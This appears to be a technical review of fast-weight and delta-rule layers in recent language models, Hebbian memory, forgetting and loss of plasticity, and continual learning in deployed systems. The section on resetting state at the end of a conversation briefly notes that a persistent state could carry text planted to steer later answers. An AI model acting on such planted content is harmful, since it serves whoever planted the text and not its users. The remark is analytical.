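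Growth compounds in the plain rule, but here it is linear, because the slow weights compute the value from the incoming token without using the matrix. If the same key and value arrive 20 times, the response to that key rises in 20 equal steps. This growth also has no limit, but a constant decay is enough to stop it. If the matrix loses 10% at every token and the key has length 1, the response levels off at ten times the value.

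### Two keys in one memory

Overlapping keys are a more immediate problem. Suppose a memory has a single output, so its matrix is one row of two weights. The first token has the key (1, 0) and the value 1, and the second has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value −1. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product, k₁ · k₂, is 0.6.

Hebbian writing adds 1 × (1, 0) and −1 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives the matrix (0.4, −0.8). The first key returns 0.4 instead of 1, and the second returns −0.4 instead of −1, because each query retrieves its own token's value plus 0.6 times the other token's value.

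Schlag and colleagues replaced this write with the delta rule, an error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The layer first computes what the memory already returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference:

W(next) = W + β (v − W k) kᵀ

The network computes a new write strength β, between 0 and 1, for each token. With β = 1, the first write gives (1, 0) as before. The second key should return −1, but this matrix returns 0.6, so the error is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. The layer adds −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and ends with (0.04, −1.28). The second key now returns exactly −1, but the first returns only 0.04, down from 1.

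| Writing rule | Matrix | First key returns (target 1) | Second key returns (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |
| Delta rule, β = 0.5 for the second write | (0.52, −0.64) | 0.52 | −0.2 |
| Delta rule, β = 1, both pairs seen three times | (0.88, −1.91) | 0.88 | −1 |

The matrix (1, −2) would return both values exactly, and the delta rule approaches it if the two pairs keep recurring. With Hebbian writing, the matrix instead returns 1.2 and −1.2 after three rounds, and the responses keep growing. The delta rule is therefore better for text that repeats or revises its facts, though it gives more weight to whatever came last.

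If the two keys were perpendicular, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), both rules would store both values perfectly. But at most 128 keys with 128 elements can all be perpendicular to each other, and a long text has far more tokens than that. Beyond this limit, some associations must interfere. Schlag and colleagues call this the overcapacity regime.

### Is the delta rule still Hebbian?

The delta rule's update consists of two outer products. The first is the Hebbian write of the new value, and the second has the opposite sign and removes the memory's response to the key. The rule uses only the key, the value and the memory's response, so it needs no backward pass through the network.

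The update is also a step of gradient descent. *Muir* (2026) describes it as one step on half the squared difference between the value and what the memory returns. In the first example, a unit with weights 0.2 and 0.4, gradient descent changed the weights by the same formula, with a strength of 0.1 and a target of 1.0. That target came from outside the network, whereas in a language model the slow weights produce the target.

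Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, point out that the plain Hebbian write is also a gradient step. It lowers −(W k) · v, which falls whenever the memory's response to the key moves further in the direction of the value. *FG²-GDN* (2026) calls this objective unbounded, because a larger matrix can always lower it further. The delta rule instead lowers a squared error, which has a minimum at zero, where the writing stops. So "Hebbian" and "gradient descent" overlap as descriptions of these layers, and the practical difference is whether the rule has a stopping point.

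Current models add a decay. In Gated DeltaNet, the most common version, the layer computes a number α between 0 and 1 from the current token and multiplies the whole matrix by it before each write. With a constant α of 0.99, an association that no later token refreshed would keep 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. Kimi Delta Attention, a later version, has a separate α for each element of the key (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026), so some associations can last much longer than others.

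These layers also scale every key to length 1. Each write multiplies the error for its key k by 1 − β‖k‖². When the key has length 1, this factor is between 0 and 1, so the error shrinks. With a key of length 2 and a β of 0.9, the factor would be −2.6, and every correction would overshoot, as Oja's rule does when its inputs are too strong.

### Which released models use these layers?

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion weights, in October 2025. It beat a full-attention version trained with the same recipe on every task reported in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and it generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. In July 2026 the company released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion of them. *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks the model behind the strongest proprietary models at the time, Claude Fable 5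 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but ahead of the others in its tests. Kimi K3 has 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 24 full-attention layers, according to LMSYS's post *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, also has 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

Alibaba's Qwen team published the most direct comparison in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). It trained three models of 25 billion weights that differed in three of every four attention layers. The average score over nine benchmarks was 49.9% with full attention everywhere, 51.2% when those layers could use only the last 128 tokens, and 53.8% when they used Gated DeltaNet. The Gated DeltaNet model beat full attention on eight benchmarks and scored slightly lower on the ninth, a coding test. The team says the comparison does not isolate which component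 caused each improvement.

Several other models also have about three delta-rule layers for each attention layer. *dQwen3.5* (2026) gives the layer counts for the smaller versions of Qwen3.5, and Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* gives them for a model from Z.ai. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes Olmo Hybrid, a smaller open model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points in test models with 5 to 15 billion weights.

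| Model | Total weights | Delta-rule layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear (2025) | 48 billion | 75% | *Olmo Hybrid* |
| Qwen3.5, smaller versions (2026) | 0.75 to 9 billion | 75% | *dQwen3.5* |
| Olmo Hybrid (2026) | 7 billion | Most | *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 69 of 93 | LMSYS |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (2026) | 125 billion | 75% | *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* |
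| GLM-5.3-Flash (2026) | 320 billion | 34 of 45 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | No figure | 69 of 93 | Raschka |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B (2026) | 80 billion | 75% | *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* |

Developers keep the remaining attention layers because a matrix of fixed size cannot reproduce every earlier token exactly. The Qwen team found these layers particularly important for long texts.

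At least one released model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, comes closer to the plain Hebbian rule. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), it uses Mamba-2 in 85% of its layers. *Muir* lists Mamba-2, a 2024 design by Dao and Gu, among the layers that simply add outer products and let old ones decay. So some language models contain Hebbian updates, but these updates change only the temporary matrices. Gradient descent trained all the slow weights, including the ones that determine what each layer writes.

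### Memories that train themselves

Some research designs replace the matrix with a small neural network inside the layer. A test-time training layer trains this inner network while the model is in use. For each token or small group of tokens, it updates the inner weights with a gradient step that reduces the network's error in predicting one transformed version of the input from another. Titans, which three of the *Nested Learning* researchers introduced in 2024, uses such a network as a long-term memory and combines the gradient steps with a decay that removes old content.

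If the inner network is a single matrix and the error is the squared difference between its output and the value, the update is exactly the delta rule. With two or more layers, the update is no longer Hebbian in any useful sense, because the layer must backpropagate through its inner network each time. But the inner network can then store relations between keys and values that no single matrix can represent.

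*Nested Learning* treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Behrouz and colleagues argue that a standard language model has only the fastest and the slowest. Its attention adapts to every token, while its feed-forward layers, which hold most of what it learned in training, never change after release. They compare this with anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. Their design, Hope, adds memories that update at several speeds in between. The faster ones also forget faster, and the slower ones can restore part of what is lost. Hope also learns how to change its own update rule. They report promising results on learning a new language, learning to recognize groups of object classes introduced one after another, and answering questions about new documents. They present Hope as a proof of concept, so their results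 are limited evidence of how such memories would behave in a model the size of Kimi K3.

### A transformer with Hebbian layers

The layers above replace attention. Chaudhary (2025), in *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, instead left attention alone and added fast weights to the feed-forward layers of a small transformer. The effective weight of each connection is a slow weight plus a fast weight that starts at zero for every new sequence. In the Hebbian version, the fast weights follow

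w(next) = (1 − η) w + η α x y

This is nearly the gated rule of Miconi and colleagues, with a trained coefficient α for each connection and a learning rate η that the network sets at every step. A second version replaces the product x y with the gradient of an error that the network computes from its own outputs. Chaudhary trained both versions and an ordinary transformer three times each, on five tasks.

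| Task | Measure | Hebbian | Gradient | No fast weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 5 symbols after a delay of 20 steps | Recall | 72.7% | 74.5% | 72.1% |
| Recall rewards that went with random cues | Error (lower is better) | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| Infer a formula from 10 examples | Error (lower is better) | 1.55 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| Classify photographs, one example per class | Accuracy (chance 20%) | 31.9% | 27.4% | 28.9% |
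| Classify handwritten characters, one example per class | Accuracy (chance 20%) | 23.7% | 20.1% | 19.2% |

The clearest gain is in inferring a formula, where both plastic versions cut the error by more than a fifth. Most other differences are about as large as the variation between runs. When Chaudhary switched off the Hebbian changes on the photograph task, accuracy fell by 2.3 points, less than the 3.2-point spread between runs without them. The networks were also undertrained. They had two layers and saw at most a few hundred training episodes. In an earlier study by other researchers, recurrent networks with Hebbian plasticity reached 55.5% on the same photographs.

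On the repetition task, the average learning rate η was 0.084 for the gradient version and 0.0004 for the Hebbian one, which learned in short bursts and hardly at all in between. Chaudhary then tried eight-layer networks. The gradient version became unstable after about 3,000 steps and then performed worse than the ordinary transformer. Drift was largest in the deepest layers. The Hebbian version remained stable but recalled no more than the smaller Hebbian network had. This is a hint, from one task, that a gated Hebbian rule may be easier to keep stable than repeated gradient steps.

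### What happens at the end of a conversation

In Schlag and colleagues' version of the delta rule, the matrix starts every sequence at zero. Released models do much the same. LMSYS describes one fixed-size state per request, or call to the model. The state consists of the matrices in all the delta-rule layers, and each token updates it in place. A model with such layers therefore starts each unrelated conversation in the same state, and the same text produces the same state, apart from small rounding differences. This lets testers replay a conversation to reproduce the state of the user's copy. To do the same for a plastic network whose weights have drifted for a month, they would need a record of every input.

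The software sometimes keeps the saved state after a request ends, but only to avoid repeating work. If two requests begin with the same long document, the software can store the state at the end of that document and start the second request from there. vLLM (2026) copies the stored state to a private location before the second request changes it, so one user's continuation cannot alter another's. The result should match what the model would have computed by processing the second request from the beginning.

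Errors in this machinery can be hard to notice from outputs alone. LMSYS reports that an early version recalculated the decay with a slightly different formula, so the state drifted from its proper value while every output looked correct. The team fixed this by storing the original numbers.

The reset also doesn't stop the state from changing within a single long conversation. An instruction at the start of a million-token session can fade from the delta-rule layers, though the remaining attention layers may still retrieve it. Tests on short prompts do not cover the states that arise late in such a session.

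An operator could make the changes persist by saving the state when a conversation ends and loading it at the start of the next, unrelated one. *Pathway to continual learning*, an essay by polymath707, proposes this experiment for Kimi K3. Each user's state takes about 0.22 gigabytes and holds roughly 109 million numbers, compared with 2.8 trillion slow weights. The essay argues that K3 suits the idea because it doesn't encode the positions of tokens, so a saved state does not depend on where in a text it arose. But the essay reports no results, and K3 learned to use its state within one context, so nobody knows whether a state accumulated over weeks would remain useful. A saved state would also carry over a user's mistakes, as the essay notes, and presumably any text planted to influence later answers.

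Another route would be to copy the contents of the fast weights into slow weights, as Hope's slower memories are meant to do in part. Some test-time training methods change the slow weights directly, and those changes would last unless the operator restored the original weights.

Kimi K3, as normally served, does not keep its state between unrelated conversations, and there is no clear evidence that any other model in the table does. But the reset is a choice made in the serving software, so anyone with the hardware to run an open model could remove it. Much of the code they would need already exists in software that stores and reloads states for repeated documents.

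## Why do networks that keep learning forget, or stop being able to learn?

A network that learns while in use keeps receiving new inputs, but it has a fixed number of weights to store what it learns. New changes to the weights can damage what earlier changes stored, which is called forgetting. The network can also gradually get worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. There tends to be a trade-off between protecting old knowledge and keeping the network able to learn.

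### Storing patterns in a Hopfield network

The clearest case of Hebbian forgetting is the Hopfield network, named after the physicist John Hopfield, who described it in 1982. Every unit connects to every other unit, and every activation is either +1 or −1. To store a pattern, the network multiplies the values that two units have in it and adds the product to the weight between them. With N units, the weight between units i and j is

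wᵢⱼ = (1/N) × (the sum of xᵢ xⱼ over all stored patterns)

This is the Hebbian formula with a learning rate of 1/N. Two units with the same value in a pattern come to excite each other, and two with opposite values come to inhibit each other.

To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy of it, and the units update one at a time. Each takes the value +1 if its weighted sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose four units have stored (+1, +1, −1, −1), so that every weight is +¼ or −¼, and the damaged copy is (+1, +1, −1, +1). The fourth unit receives −¼ − ¼ − ¼ = −¾ and changes to −1, which restores the pattern. The other three receive sums with the right sign and stay as they are, so the network settles into the stored pattern, which is called an attractor.

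When a network stores many patterns, each unit's sum is the correct value, about +1 or −1, plus crosstalk from the other patterns. *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023) shows that for random patterns the crosstalk behaves like a sum of random signs. With P patterns and N units, its typical size is about √(P/N). A unit takes the wrong sign when the crosstalk is opposite in sign to the correct value and larger than 1 in size.

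| Patterns stored in 1,000 units | Typical crosstalk | Units that go wrong at the first update |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 3 in a million |
| 138 | 0.37 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 12 in 1,000 |

Each wrong unit then sends a wrong signal to all the others. The network corrects these errors when it stores few patterns, but when it stores too many, the errors spread until its state no longer resembles the pattern.

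Hopfield put the storage limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit, and Amit and colleagues later calculated 0.138, according to *Attractor Metabolic Networks*. At 0.138, a network of 1,000 units can store 138 patterns, with a few wrong units in each recalled pattern. If every pattern has to be an exact resting state, the limit for N units is N/(4 ln N), according to *Robust Exponential Memory in Hopfield Networks*, or about 36 patterns for 1,000 units.

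Beyond 0.138, the network loses all its patterns at once. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, call this the blackout catastrophe. Because the rule treats all patterns alike, each has an equally strong signal and equally strong crosstalk, so when the crosstalk is too strong for one pattern, it is too strong for all of them.

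### Forgetting the oldest patterns first

A network can avoid the blackout by letting old patterns fade, so that it never reaches the limit. Slight weight decay does this, and so does a bound on the weights. In Giorgio Parisi's 1986 version, which has a hard bound, each new pattern moves every weight one step up or down.

Limiting the size of weights can erase what a network learned earlier. Suppose two weights start at zero and can't go beyond two steps in either direction. The oldest pattern moves the first weight up and the second down, and the next three patterns move both up. The first weight goes to 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the second to −1, 0, 1 and 2. Both end at 2, so they hold no trace of the oldest pattern. Without the limit, they would end at 4 and 2, and the difference would remain.

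Different weights reach the bound at different times, so a pattern fades gradually. In *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network*, Lepre (2026) derives the effect on recall. A pattern's signal weakens with age, but the crosstalk is the same for patterns of every age. The signals of the oldest patterns therefore fall below the crosstalk first, while recent patterns can still be recalled.

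With a higher bound, weights take longer to reach it and memories last longer, but more old traces remain and the crosstalk grows. For a network of 1,000 units, the best bound is about 11 steps from zero, and the network can then recall its 40 most recent patterns. If the bound is more than about twice as high, the network cannot recall even the newest pattern. Lepre's simulations of networks of up to 6,400 units agreed well with the theory on how far back the memory reaches, but were not enough to determine exactly how high the bound can be before the network fails to recall the newest pattern.

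The drawback is lower capacity, since 40 patterns is less than a third of 138. *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021) reports a similar loss in a different design, where gradual forgetting reduced capacity to about 0.18, compared with about 0.9 in an earlier model.

Zenke and Laborieux warn that "catastrophic forgetting" has two meanings. In Hopfield networks it means the blackout, which overwriting old patterns prevents, while in the layered networks of most AI systems it means the overwriting itself.

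### Overwriting in layered networks

Split-MNIST, a standard demonstration of forgetting, uses the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. A network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on through five tasks, without seeing earlier digits again. Networks trained by gradient descent score nearly 100% on the first task after learning it, but after the later tasks their score on it falls close to 50%, about what guessing would give.

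The same network can learn all ten digits if the examples come in random order, so it has enough capacity. It forgets because gradient descent lowers the error only on the current examples. Training can therefore change weights that an earlier task depends on, much as the second key overwrote the first in the delta-rule memory. If the earlier task was to refuse dangerous requests, the same process would erase safety training.

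The more easily a network changes, the faster it learns new tasks and the more it forgets old ones. Researchers call this tradeoff the stability–plasticity dilemma. They usually measure it by testing the network on every task after each stage of training. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the end of their own training and the end of all training. A task whose accuracy falls from 99% to 60% contributes −39 points to that average. Forward transfer is the gain on a task from training on earlier tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses both measures to compare ways of updating language models. Neither measure detects loss of plasticity, so researchers also have to check how well the network learns each new task over a long sequence.

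### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training. *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks* (Safa, 2024) points out that the store grows with experience, which is a problem for small devices. A related approach adds units for each new task, so the network grows instead.

A second approach protects the weights that matter most for old tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

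error on new task + (λ/2) × (the sum over all weights of Ω × (change in the weight)²)

Ω is the importance of each weight for the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of protection. Suppose a network with two weights has learned a first task with the values 1 and 0. The error on this task is 5 × (w₁ − 1)² + 0.05 × w₂², so it depends heavily on the first weight and barely on the second. The new task needs the two weights to add up to 3, and its error is half the squared difference from 3. With λ = 1, training on it gives these results:

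| Protection | Weights after the new task | Their sum (target 3) | Error on the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 and 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.05 |
| Equal, Ω = 10 for both | 1.17 and 0.17 | 1.33 | 0.14 |
| By importance, Ω = 10 and 0.1 | 1.02 and 1.80 | 2.82 | 0.16 |

Protecting all weights equally preserves performance on the old task but prevents the network from learning the new one. Protecting each weight according to its importance to the old task nearly achieves both, because the second weight is free to change.

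Elastic weight consolidation estimates each weight's importance in a separate step after each task, from how sensitive the network's predictions are to that weight. Synaptic intelligence, also from 2017, estimates importance during training instead, by keeping a running record for each weight. A weight that lowered the error a lot while moving only a little is rated as highly important. This record can be kept locally at each connection, which makes the method more plausible for a brain.

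Both methods store at least two extra numbers per weight, its importance and its old value. They also need a signal when one task ends and the next begins, which a network in everyday use doesn't get. The example above is unusually favourable because each weight affects the old task separately. In a real network the effect of one weight depends on many others, so a single importance value per weight is only a rough approximation.

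Sparse coding reduces the overlap between the units that respond to different inputs. If only a few units respond to each input, a Hebbian rule changes only their connections. In a layer of 100 units, two unrelated inputs that each activate 50 units share 25 on average. If each activates five, they share any units only about a quarter of the time. However, related inputs will still share units, and with so few active units the network can describe each input less precisely.

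Another group of methods gives every connection both fast and slow components. Theory suggests that connections with a single component store long-term memories poorly. If simple on–off connections flip with a fixed probability whenever the network stores something, a memory's lifetime grows only logarithmically with the number of connections. With a flip probability of 10%, going from 1 million connections to 100 million makes memories last only 50% longer.

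Benna and Fusi (2016) therefore modelled a connection as a row of beakers joined by pipes. The water level in the first beaker is the weight, and the later beakers are larger and change more slowly. Suppose there are only two beakers, and the second has ten times the area of the first. If both are empty and a single experience raises the first beaker's level to 1, the level drops to 0.09 once the water has spread. But if repeated experience has filled both to 1 and something then empties the first, water flows back and restores it to 0.91. In the full model, the strength of a memory relative to the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of time, so 10% remains after 100 steps. In earlier models it was inversely proportional to time, so only 1% remained.

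Benna and Fusi's connections need no task boundaries, but they require storing several numbers per weight. The theory also assumes that memories are unrelated and that increases and decreases in weight balance, which is rarely true of real data. Kaplanis and colleagues (2018), whose results Zenke and Laborieux review, used reinforcement learning to train networks alternately on two simple control games. A network with Benna and Fusi's connections relearned each game faster, while one with ordinary connections could not relearn the first game at all after learning the second. Nobody has shown that this works for much harder tasks.

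A common way to reduce forgetting in language models is self-distillation, which trains the new version of a model to stay close to the previous version's answers. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on tool use, then finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each. Of the eight methods tested, only a self-distillation method ended with all three scores at or above their starting level. But the distillation methods struggled to replace outdated facts in a test that used Wikipedia facts that had changed.

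The same comparison included a method that freezes the weights and rewrites the model's instructions. It gained almost 40 points on finance, then lost nearly all of them during the biology stage. So a model with frozen weights can also forget if its operators keep rewriting a short text it depends on.

### Do Hebbian rules forget less?

There is a reasonable argument that Hebbian networks should forget less than networks trained by gradient descent. When activity is sparse, a Hebbian rule leaves the weights of inactive units unchanged, which protects what those units have stored. Gradient descent also leaves some weights unchanged, but it has no built-in tendency towards sparse activity.

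Safa tested this with a one-layer sparse coding network that learned the ten handwritten digits one at a time. It kept far more accuracy on the earlier digits than an ordinary one-layer network trained on labels. The comparison is weak because the ordinary network had no protection against forgetting and the dataset was very small.

The survey's rule also uses error correction, so it isn't purely Hebbian. It is a form of the delta rule in which the error is the difference between the input and the network's reconstruction of it, and this correction may explain part of the advantage.

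Most of the other evidence in the survey comes from MNIST or similar small images. Ororbia and colleagues tested a network that uses local learning rules against elastic weight consolidation, synaptic intelligence and other methods on three such tests, and the network scored highest. It also detected new tasks by itself, from a sudden rise in its reconstruction error. In another study, a spiking network kept over 90% accuracy after learning the ten MNIST digits one by one, but only with a dopamine-like signal that controlled which units could change.

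The most practical tests put such networks on drones that mapped a warehouse as they flew. A Hebbian network that learned only when its reconstruction error rose did better than one that learned all the time, which became unstable in some settings. All the flights took place in one kind of environment. Moving from indoors to outdoors would be a harder test of forgetting, and Safa lists it as an open question.

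The best recent benchmark results come from *HLML-SNN*, a 2026 conference paper by Xu, Xue and colleagues that combines a Hebbian rule with meta-learning in a spiking network with one hidden layer. For each new task, the network makes three small Hebbian updates on 20% of the examples. Gradient descent then adjusts the starting weights for the next round to reduce the error on the other 80%.

| Test | Chance | Full method | Best rival | Hebbian rule alone |
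|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 tasks | 50% | 99.1% | 99.1% | No figure |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 50% | 93.1% | 84.5% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 10% | 90.2% | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 20% | 88.2% | 86.6% | No figure |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | 5% | 67.0% | 53.2% | No figure |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 tasks | 10% | 71.5% | 70.1% | No figure |

The results in the last column suggest that gradient descent, rather than the Hebbian rule, prevents forgetting, and that the Hebbian rule makes training faster. The network did no better than guessing without the gradient steps; without the Hebbian steps, it stayed accurate but took three to five times as long to train. The settings also support this, because with a learning rate of 0.00001, one round of three Hebbian steps can change a weight by at most about 0.00003.

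The test conditions also favor the full method. The network is told which task each picture belongs to, so on CIFAR-10 it only chooses between two classes. Most of the visual processing happens in a separate network that was already trained on ImageNet with backpropagation and does not change during continual learning, so it cannot forget. On Tiny ImageNet with ten tasks, the method scored 80.1% when the ImageNet training had included the same classes, but only 67.0% when it had not. The headline figures are also slightly better than the averages over five runs. For CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, the average was 87.2%, with a spread of about one point, so the method's lead over the best rival is uncertain.

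Xu and colleagues also provide a clear example of the stability–plasticity dilemma. They varied the step size of the gradient descent on CIFAR-10:

| Step size | First task at the end | Last task at the end | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.1% | 97.9% | 88.2% |
| 0.001 | 89.4% | 97.0% | 90.2% |
| 0.0001 | 93.9% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| 0.00001 | 96.0% | 85.5% | 91.2% |

Large weight updates favour the newest task, and small ones favour the oldest. The best compromise depends on how many tasks will follow, which a developer cannot know for a system in open-ended use.

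These studies show that sparse activity and well-chosen signals can reduce forgetting in small Hebbian networks, but not that Hebbian rules forget less than gradient descent under equal conditions. The theory also gives little reason to expect that they would. Hebbian rules also assume that the inputs keep the same statistics, as Safa notes, and Oja's rule lost its earlier solution when the correlation between its inputs changed sign.

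### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become unable to learn a task that it would have learned easily at the start. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the main demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired up ImageNet's classes to make a long series of equally difficult tasks, such as telling cats from houses. Networks trained by gradient descent reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, even with well-chosen settings, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

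In a second test, an 18-layer network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time, while still training on the earlier ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but once all 100 classes had been added, its accuracy was 5% lower. In a third, a simulated ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its surroundings had not changed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt.

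Dohare and colleagues found that the weights in these networks grew, many units became inactive, and the remaining units became more alike. Steps of the same size alter a network with large weights much less, since a step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. If a unit turns negative sums into zero and its sum is negative for every input, gradient descent cannot update its weights, because a small change in them would not change the output.

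Under a Hebbian rule, a unit that stops responding also stops learning, unless something such as a homeostatic rule revives it. But Dohare and colleagues used gradient descent in all their experiments, so their results don't show how quickly a Hebbian network would lose plasticity, or whether homeostasis would prevent it.

Their own method, continual backpropagation, replaces little-used units instead of adjusting them. It keeps a running score for every unit:

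score(next) = 0.99 × score + 0.01 × |activation| × (the sum of the sizes of the unit's outgoing weights)

From time to time the method picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zero weights keep the new unit from affecting the network until it has learned something useful. New units are exempt from replacement for a set number of updates. In the CIFAR-100 test, the method replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

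This kept networks learning for 5,000 ImageNet tasks and eliminated the loss of learning ability on CIFAR-100. Penalising large weights also helped on ImageNet, as did adding small random changes to all the weights. With the ant, though, the penalty alone made the weights so small that the ant could not settle on a good way of walking. Some standard techniques, including normalisation and the optimiser Adam, worsened the loss of learning ability in tests on MNIST images with scrambled pixels.

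Resets could erase units that matter only for rare inputs, a risk these experiments were not designed to measure. A unit's score decays quickly, with only 0.004% of it left after 1,000 updates without activity, so a unit that matters for one input in 10,000 will usually look useless. Dohare and colleagues kept training on old classes in the CIFAR-100 test because they wanted to study plasticity rather than forgetting. In a deployed system, mistakes on rare inputs might do the most harm.

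### How far are language models affected?

Until recently, the evidence on plasticity loss in language models came mostly from very small networks, artificial text or a handful of tasks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents words. They trained the models on 5 billion tokens in each of eight languages, from English to Russian, then repeated the cycle. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its error fell.

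At first, most of the models became better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because the other languages helped, but all of them eventually got worse. The smallest two began to decline after the first round and the 83-million-weight model after the seventh. The changes were small. The largest model had improved by only a little over 1.5% before it began to decline. Models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also declined, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

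The number of 5-billion-token tasks T before the decline begins fits

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights. A model ten times as large lasts about 6.7 times as long. For a model with 1 billion weights the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion weights about 9 trillion. Springer and colleagues (2025) had found that models with 1 billion weights responded less well to later training once they had read more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent effect at that point. Both results fit the formula.

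For Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, the formula would put the start of the decline at more than 1,000 trillion tokens. This extrapolates by a factor of about 9,000 from the largest model tested, and the formula fit two of the smaller models poorly. The estimate still suggests that the largest models would face forgetting sooner than loss of plasticity, since forgetting appeared in the Qwen3-8B tests after a single change of task.

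Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues could not find a single cause for the loss of plasticity. In the model with 53 million weights, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity, even though its share of nearly inactive units had stopped rising after the fifth round. Average weight size did not consistently follow the decline either. Without a known cause, developers cannot yet tell from one number when a model is losing its ability to learn. They also have no remedy without drawbacks. In a 2026 study by Han and colleagues, stronger weight decay kept models more plastic but raised their error in the original training.

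## Which systems in use change their weights, and why not freeze them all?

Forgetting and loss of plasticity affect only systems that keep learning. Few of the neural networks now in use change their own weights. Most adapt in some other way or stay the same until their developers release a new version.

### Levels of adaptation

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* sorts AI systems by where they keep what they learn after release. At the lowest level, a system keeps nothing, so earlier questions don't affect its responses. At the next level, it adapts within a conversation but loses the adaptation when the conversation ends. A system with an external store, such as a file of notes about the user, can read in one conversation what it wrote in another. At the highest level, experience after release changes the system's own parameters, usually its weights.

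A system can combine several levels. A chatbot with a memory feature may still run on a frozen model, because only the highest level changes the weights. The fast weights in models such as Kimi K3 count as adaptation within a conversation, because the software normally discards them afterwards. The paper also leaves out new versions from the developer and one-off fine-tuning by a user, because neither is continuous or automatic.

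Safety also depends on whether all users share one model or each has a copy. A bad update to a shared model reaches everyone, but the developer has only one set of weights to test and, if necessary, restore. Separate copies limit the damage to one user but are much harder to test. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, expects at least as many models as users. If a million users each received an update every night, testing each copy for one minute would keep about 700 machines busy around the clock.

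Developers can also choose between updating weights in batches and updating them continuously. With batches, they train a candidate away from users, compare it with the version in service and decide whether to release it. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for software that plans a car's path, measures whether each candidate is better overall and identifies the situations it fails that the old version handled. If the old version passes 940 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 950, the new one may have fixed 30 failures and introduced 20. Backward transfer can miss these new failures because it compares the model with an earlier training stage, which may not be the version in service.

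An always-on system has no separate candidate to test. Its weights change while it works, as in a plastic network.

### What is in use

Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, is a prominent commercial example of a system whose weights are updated frequently. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi report in *Position* (2026) that it handles over 400 million requests a day, and that each cycle of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Each version therefore serves roughly 25 to 33 million requests before the next one replaces it. Updates are this frequent because Cursor Tab is trained with a policy gradient, a method that makes rewarded outputs more likely. The method needs feedback on the current version's outputs, so older feedback soon becomes useless.

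Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one. The expected reward is then positive only if the user would accept the suggestion more than a third of the time, and the model learns to offer nothing when the odds are worse. Cursor Tab ended up showing 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. We can't tell from these figures how much of this came from updating every two hours and how much simply from learning from users.

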